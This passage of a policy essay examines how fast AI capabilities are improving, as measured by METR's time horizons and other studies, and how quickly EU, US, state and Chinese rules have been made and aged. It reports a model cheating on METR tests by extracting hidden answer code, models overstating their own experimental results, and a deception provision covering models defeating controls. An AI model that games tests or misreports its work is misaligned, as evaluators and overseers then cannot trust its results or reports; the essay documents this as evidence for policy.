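Narayanan thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because while they still have to make some of the decisions, they can notice a problem and stop. Full self-improvement would remove those chances, since one model would design the next in a closed loop. He therefore considers the closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". Unlike a compute threshold, which applies whether or not anyone is supervising the work, a rule about closed loops would address the loss of supervision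 directly.

Such a rule would limit how companies develop AI, an area Narayanan had earlier said governments should focus on less. It brings him closer to people who want to slow AI research or ban self-improvement, though he would leave most other development alone. The rule would also be hard to write. If an employee approves each new training run in five minutes without understanding it, human oversight is only nominal. Inspectors would have to judge whether staff understood the work well enough to object, and whether the company would stop if they objected. They would need to be inside the company before it removed people from the loop, even if hospitals and schools were slow to adopt the models it had already sold.

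## How fast language models are improving, and how well anyone can tell

A waiting period or a rule on closed loops is easier to design if someone can measure how fast AI is improving. The argument from pace also starts from the claim that frontier models are improving fast, and the best-known evidence for that is a chart METR first published in March 2025. It plots the length of task each leading model can complete against its release date, and the trend rises steeply. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits the chart with helping to build support for a slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

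### From timed humans to a fitted curve

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it:

1. They write self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically.
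2. They pay professionals to do each task as quickly as possible, and average the successful times (using the geometric mean) to get the task's length.
3. They run the model on each task six times.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

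ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

METR estimates α and β from the model's successes and failures. A larger β means the model's chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only for tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The headline horizon therefore overstates the length of tasks that users can rely on a model to complete.

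A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an employee's day, because METR's contractors start each task without knowing the code, like a new hire, and an employee who already knew it would finish sooner. The model's failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

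### Seven months or four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
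|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Updated | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Updated | 89 days | 17 times |

METR tested nearly the same models from 2023 onward on both task sets, so much of the difference between 165 and 131 days comes from the tasks. Its estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the updated set, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. Over the four years the law takes in the earlier example, horizons would grow about 175-fold on the slowest trend in the table and about 2,300-fold on the 131-day trend, though it would be unwise to plan around either figure.

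The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. However, this uncertainty affects the trend fairly little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, even though individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors changed with the length of the task, for example because METR recruited stronger people for the harder ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

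Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at about four minutes, so some of its steepness may come from crossing this range. They still accept that horizons have grown exponentially.

The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, which included METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Computers can check answers most easily in coding and mathematics, so these results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

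### The newest models are off the scale

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By January 2026 it had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

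METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's test result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
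|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

On the 131-day trend, models would need about 20 months to go from 11.3 hours to 270. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI supplied and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement was reasonable, but METR was using the trend to interpret a model whose results were supposed to test the trend.

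Testing models on longer tasks may not fully solve the problem of measuring progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in her blog Planned Obsolescence that very long tasks differ in kind from short ones, because a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces, while one person has to fix a small bug from start to finish. If AI agents can do the pieces and manage the division, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. But if it works even partly, a model's time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable improvement in its underlying ability.

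METR updated its tests again on 20 November, publishing results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving even here, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

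### Ordinary work is messier

The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

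These figures are strong evidence against the idea that a model with a one-day horizon can do a day of an employee's work. They are weaker evidence that models are poor at the tasks METR sets, because real requests can be vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, is far ahead.

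The gap between tests and ordinary work matters more in some areas of regulation than in others. A model that replaces a department has to handle vague instructions and office politics, whereas breaking into a network is a well-defined goal, and the attacker can easily tell whether the attempt has worked. Hacking is therefore closer to METR's tasks than most jobs are, so slow progress at office work is little reassurance about cyberattacks.

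### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to determine whether the company's progress had sped up. During their eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, training metrics and internal forecasts. However, Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

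The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. A single test is useful only over a limited range, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. If models A and B take an easy test, and B and C take a hard one, researchers can use B's two results to compare A with C. However, the resulting points have no everyday meaning, so when METR says Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, it does not mean that they become twice as useful.

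| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with Anthropic's earlier rate, unless noted |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times the earlier rate for those models |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

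The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these.

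In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that preparing an experiment faster doesn't shorten the queue for a training run, and that trying more ideas doesn't guarantee any will work.

The 1.9 figure has a plausible rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't speed up by about that much until late 2025. Anthropic may have been late to get the full benefit of reasoning models, which would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller across all developers. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new speed, whereas if AI is increasingly speeding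 up research, that progress should keep accelerating.

METR may have seen evidence that would help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

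The assessment showed how much a company's public wording can leave out. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The timing was also awkward. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported the findings as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome faster progress, while regulators might take it as a reason to step in.

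Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Legislators could also write rules that apply when acceleration is expected, because a rule that applies only after regulators have measured it will take effect late if companies hold most of the evidence.

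### Experiments on automated research

Language models can help with research more easily than they can lead it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had the unfair advantage of already knowing about the human method, and they still did not fully solve the problem.

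*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These experiments fit METR's finding better than they might seem to, because a company can speed up a good deal without automating the whole process if researchers choose the questions and AI does the engineering. The experiments are evidence that the models tested in 2026 could not replace good researchers, which is a reason to doubt that a closed loop already exists, but they are too small to show how long this will remain true. The overstated write-ups are also a warning for any company that relies on AI to report on its own experiments, because people may approve results they would have rejected if they had checked them.

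### The price of a given ability

Finding the frontier becomes harder as models improve. It is easier to track the price of a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same performance cost 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average.

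If prices kept falling at the average rate, an AI job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two years. Training is also getting cheaper, and Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make it about six times more efficient each year.

Falling cost is probably the most useful of these trends for a legislator worried about misuse. A dangerous hacking operation that only a wealthy state can afford this year may be within the budget of criminal gangs fairly soon. But AI also gets cheaper for defenders, and cheaper AI doesn't lower the price of laboratory equipment. A falling price also doesn't show that a model has a dangerous ability.

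### The supposed stall of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That month the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models performed at similar levels and none had taken a large lead by improving itself. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI harmful and said events had effectively disproved it. Both worked for an administration that wanted to limit AI regulation, and a stall in progress would have removed one of the main reasons to regulate quickly.

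METR's figures did not show a stall even then. On the task set METR used at the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5's was 138 minutes in August. At that rate the horizon doubles in a little under seven months, almost exactly the long-run trend, although both models' confidence intervals are wide. Epoch AI had also recorded steady gains over the previous year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025.

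GPT-5 probably seemed disappointing because OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4, and users compared it with the latest of them. On METR's updated tasks, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 60-fold increase in less than two and a half years. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes by November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though that last estimate is highly uncertain.

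Sacks was partly right, since no company has pulled far ahead of all its rivals. But neither the similarity of leading models nor disappointment with GPT-5 was good evidence about risk. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts that GPT-5 was among the models companies released with extra safeguards in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. GPT-5's modest improvement over earlier models was therefore not a good reason for legislators to relax. Conversely, one unusually strong model doesn't prove that progress has permanently accelerated.

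### The record of the forecasters

Forecasters have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expects faster progress than most people do, but he was also too cautious. He predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

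People close to the evidence also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, after seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours on the kinds of software task METR uses. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

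This record weakens arguments for waiting that assume AI will progress slowly. It doesn't show that the most dramatic forecasts are right, since company leaders' forecasts overshot and 18 months is a short period in which everyone faced the same surprises. Test scores and revenue are also easier to predict than harm. Kokotajlo's forecasts, for example, were much better on technology than on society.

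In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and other researchers proposed requirements that tighten when models reach certain capabilities. Forecasting errors would affect these requirements less than a law that sets a fixed date. But governments can't wait for a dangerous ability to appear before making preparations such as hiring testers, so they should start earlier than the typical forecast would suggest.

### What legislators can infer

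These measures track capability, cost or expectations, not danger. A model's time horizon could double because it got better at writing web applications, with no effect on biological risk. Another model could learn to find one especially damaging kind of software flaw while its overall score barely changed.

| Measure | What a legislator can reasonably infer | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
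| METR's time horizons | Models can complete much longer checkable tasks than they could in 2023 | How capable the newest models are, or which jobs they can do |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | The company's progress has probably sped up, with help from AI | How much, or whether it will keep accelerating |
| Experiments on automated research | The models tested were not good substitutes for human researchers | When that will change |
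| Cost of a fixed test score | Existing abilities are quickly becoming affordable to more people | Whether those abilities are dangerous |
| Forecasting record | Plans should allow for faster progress than most people expect | The date of any particular risk |

A rule that would block a model requires direct tests of the danger it names, such as the British institute's simulated attacks on a company network. The pace of progress is more useful for deciding how often to repeat those tests. If abilities can change substantially in four months, yearly tests are too infrequent, even if nobody can tell whether the latest model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270.

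## How fast governments have acted, and how long their rules have lasted

People who cite the pace of AI progress as a reason for urgent regulation assume that laws arrive far too late to keep up with new models. Their best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed and which will not apply in full until 2028.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

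The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its makers would have to test and document it. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, did not fit this scheme because they have no single use. ChatGPT came out nineteen months after the proposal, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, but Emborg recalls in Verfassungsblog that they were still fighting over it in the last weeks of 2023.

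The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page give most of the later dates.

| Date | What happened, or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, without rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes them |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, but its main duties do not apply yet |
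| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices begin, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin, without fines |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban begins, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses begin (originally August 2026) |
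| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin (originally August 2027) |

Developers of language models had no duties under the Act until 51 months after it was proposed, and the Commission could not fine them until 63 months after. It is fairer to count from ChatGPT's launch, when most legislators noticed the problem. Counted that way, the delays were 32 and 44 months, so the four years assumed in the earlier example were not far off.

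The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

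But enforcement depends on having enough staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while Britain's institute, which cannot fine anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

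The postponed rules cover high-risk uses, not general-purpose models. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were unfinished. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so without the standards companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required. The Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline that August, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

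Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU should have fixed them instead of delaying them. Supporters of the demands could also object to the delay, because people turned down for jobs by biased software will wait sixteen months longer for protection.

European procedure is slow, but it doesn't always take years. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval the following June. The EU institutions took more than three years to pass the Act, but about seven months to amend it and add the ban on sexual images.

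### What Congress did with its AI bills

Only 4.23% of American AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached a final outcome, according to *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). This is the most quoted American figure.

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin explain how they got the same figure in an earlier project, *From Proposals to Enactment*. They collected 150 AI bills from Congress's website, up to August 2025, and recorded where each one ended up. They then calculated an action rate:

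action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

A bill that Congress votes down therefore raises the rate as much as one it passes. Congress passed three bills, none of them about AI safety, and rejected one. Another 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after their introduction, 14 expired, and 13 were placed on a calendar but never received a vote.

Four bills out of 150 is 2.7%, not 4.23%, and the researchers don't explain the difference in their poster. The percentage also depends on which bills they counted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023 alone, more than this study found in almost nine years, so the two counts must use very different definitions of an AI bill.

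Even if the figure is right, it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The researchers give an action rate of only 6.25% for bills of all kinds. The rate also doesn't measure speed. Members of Congress introduce many bills to stake out a position, and several bills may cover the same ground. If Congress passed one good AI safety law and dropped 149 competing bills, its action rate would be under 1%.

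The study's most surprising result, that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, is weak evidence. The researchers tested twelve factors, and only the number of sponsors had a clear effect (p = 0.027). If none of the twelve had mattered and the tests were independent, there would still have been about a 28% chance of at least one result that strong.

### California and New York

States have been much more active than the federal government. By July 2026 they had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, puts the states' enactment rate at eight times the federal rate.

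How long California took to regulate catastrophic AI risks depends on which bill the count starts from. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025. SB 53 relied on transparency and reporting instead of direct rules on how companies operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its introduction. Counting from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years to bring a law on catastrophic risks into force, and that law was weaker than the original bill.

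New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a July 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The time from bill to binding duties is about 12 months in California and about 22 in New York, while the EU needed 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. The state laws are also much shorter and cover far fewer companies.

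### Attempts to override the states

While Congress failed to pass its own safety rules, some members tried to block the states' rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that such a bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, instead of the 60 that opponents can usually insist on. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1.

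In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the California and New York laws both survived.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create substantial new federal rules for AI developers and override many state rules. LawAI described it as a compromise that everyone hates.

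These attempts affect how long state rules last. Since Newsom signed SB 53, a company deciding whether to build a permanent compliance team for it has had to consider whether Congress might override the law.

### When governments moved quickly

China has written rules for language models much faster than the EU. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ChatGPT came out five days later. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

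Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that the 2022 rules quickly became obsolete: ChatGPT overtook them within days, and even their terminology became outdated. He is right that the regulator had to write new rules within months, but the old ones remained useful. They required companies to label synthetic content, and the 2023 measures refer back to them on that point, so officials could add to existing rules, which is quicker than starting again.

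A democracy can't easily copy China's speed. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the 2023 measures without a legislative vote, and companies had little ability to challenge them in public or in court. The measures also require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so the fast procedure produced censorship along with consumer protection. A democratic government could still adopt the practice of issuing short rules on one problem at a time.

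Italy acted even faster, using the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes, and restored the service within about a month. However, the law covers only privacy, so the authority could not have used it to investigate whether the model helped people build weapons.

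The American government has acted quickly through the president. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) describes the order as a break with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The export-control directive against Fable 5 followed ten days later.

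Presidents can sign and revoke executive orders quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government when they trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It ended because voters had elected a different president, not because advances in models had made it obsolete.

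### How much models change while a law is being written

METR's two best-known estimates are that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every 7 months or every 4.3 months. If a process takes T months and the doubling time is d months, that length grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

A three-year legislative process contains about 5 doublings on the slower estimate and 8.4 on the faster one.

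| Process | Time | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month rule-making | 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| China's 2023 measures, from ChatGPT's launch to taking effect | 8.5 months | 2.3 times | 3.9 times |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.9 times |
| A three-year legislative process | 36 months | 35 times | 330 times |

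The gap between the two estimates hardly matters for a six-month process, but over three years one estimate implies a model that has improved a great deal and the other implies a model that legislators would barely recognise. A legislature that can't tell which estimate is right therefore has an extra reason to keep its procedures short, or to leave the details to someone who can revise them.

Most dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing, so these trends do not mean that AI becomes 35 or 330 times more dangerous while a bill is pending. For example, the simulated network attack that the British institute uses would take a skilled human about 20 hours. If models can currently manage one-hour tasks of that kind, they would reach 20 hours after about 30 months on the slower trend and about 19 months on the faster one. At that point they would go from usually failing at the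 attack to usually succeeding, and a further doubling in task length would make little difference to it.

Other risks, such as biological attacks, may not follow the trend at all, and defences change too. Risk could also rise faster than the trend if one new skill removes the last obstacle to an attack. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to how outdated the evidence from a bill's first hearing might be when the law takes effect, but not to how much harm the delay will do.

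### Why laws count operations

Slow lawmaking would be less worrying if the finished rules lasted. The best test so far is the compute threshold, because it is the most technical part of these laws and so the most likely to become outdated.

Legislators had good reasons to base the law's threshold on the number of operations used in training. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Experts who disagree about a model's dangers can still agree on how many operations went into it. Training above the threshold is also expensive, so the law doesn't apply to most small companies and universities.

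The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a little below most estimates for GPT-4. Developers of such models have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, which was above any model publicly known at the time. SB 1047 and later SB 53 used the same number. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

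When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold.

### How the thresholds have aged

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

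California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report when they release a frontier model. Less than a year after the law took effect, most new models from one of the leading developers apparently fell outside its definition of a frontier model. The law doesn't require a report for a model below its threshold, however capable the model is.

The immediate damage is probably small. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports on its models, and a company keeps some duties under SB 53 as long as it has trained or started to train at least one model above the threshold. Commenters on backslashN's post guess that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, are above it. But a less careful company could use the same technical approach and have no duty to tell the public anything about its new models.

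Dickinson and Frazier had expected the opposite problem, that ordinary models would cross the threshold as computing got cheaper. Both can happen at once, because companies train larger models while algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after about fifteen months a developer could match a model trained at California's threshold with a tenth of the computing, which is the EU's threshold.

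The disclosure also matters for treaties, because several proposals for slowing AI rely on inspectors who monitor the largest computing clusters. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less computing than outsiders believed, dangerous models could come from clusters that nobody is monitoring. One company's figures for one year aren't enough to show whether that is so, but they are a reason not to base a treaty on a single number.

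### Who can change the number

An outdated threshold does little harm if somebody can update it, and the EU prepared for this better than California did. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of amendment that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such cases, although Parekh, citing The New York Times, notes that the panel's 60 members were appointed only in June 2026.

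California twice considered something similar and dropped it. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes a new state body that would have set the number of operations from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope to keep up with technology, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes once a year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature must pass another law to adopt them.

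The first recommendation is therefore due within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure. Legislators could lower the number, but on the estimate above, the new one might also be out of date in little more than a year. They could instead rely on the revenue test, which better algorithms don't affect, and cover every highly capable model from a large developer. That would miss a small company that invents a much better method. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed.

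### Duties that depend less on technology

A duty to report accidents should go out of date more slowly than a threshold, because no plausible change in training methods would make a reporting deadline obsolete. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

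Even so, the reporting duty depends on the threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that involve frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents with other models. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and hurt someone, this part of the law would not require a report. The duty could have lasted for decades without the threshold, which was likely to become outdated sooner than any other part of the law.

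A second problem is how SB 53 defines an incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to defeat its controls can count too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI would have had to report it under the deception provision, if at all, and lawyers could dispute whether that provision applied.

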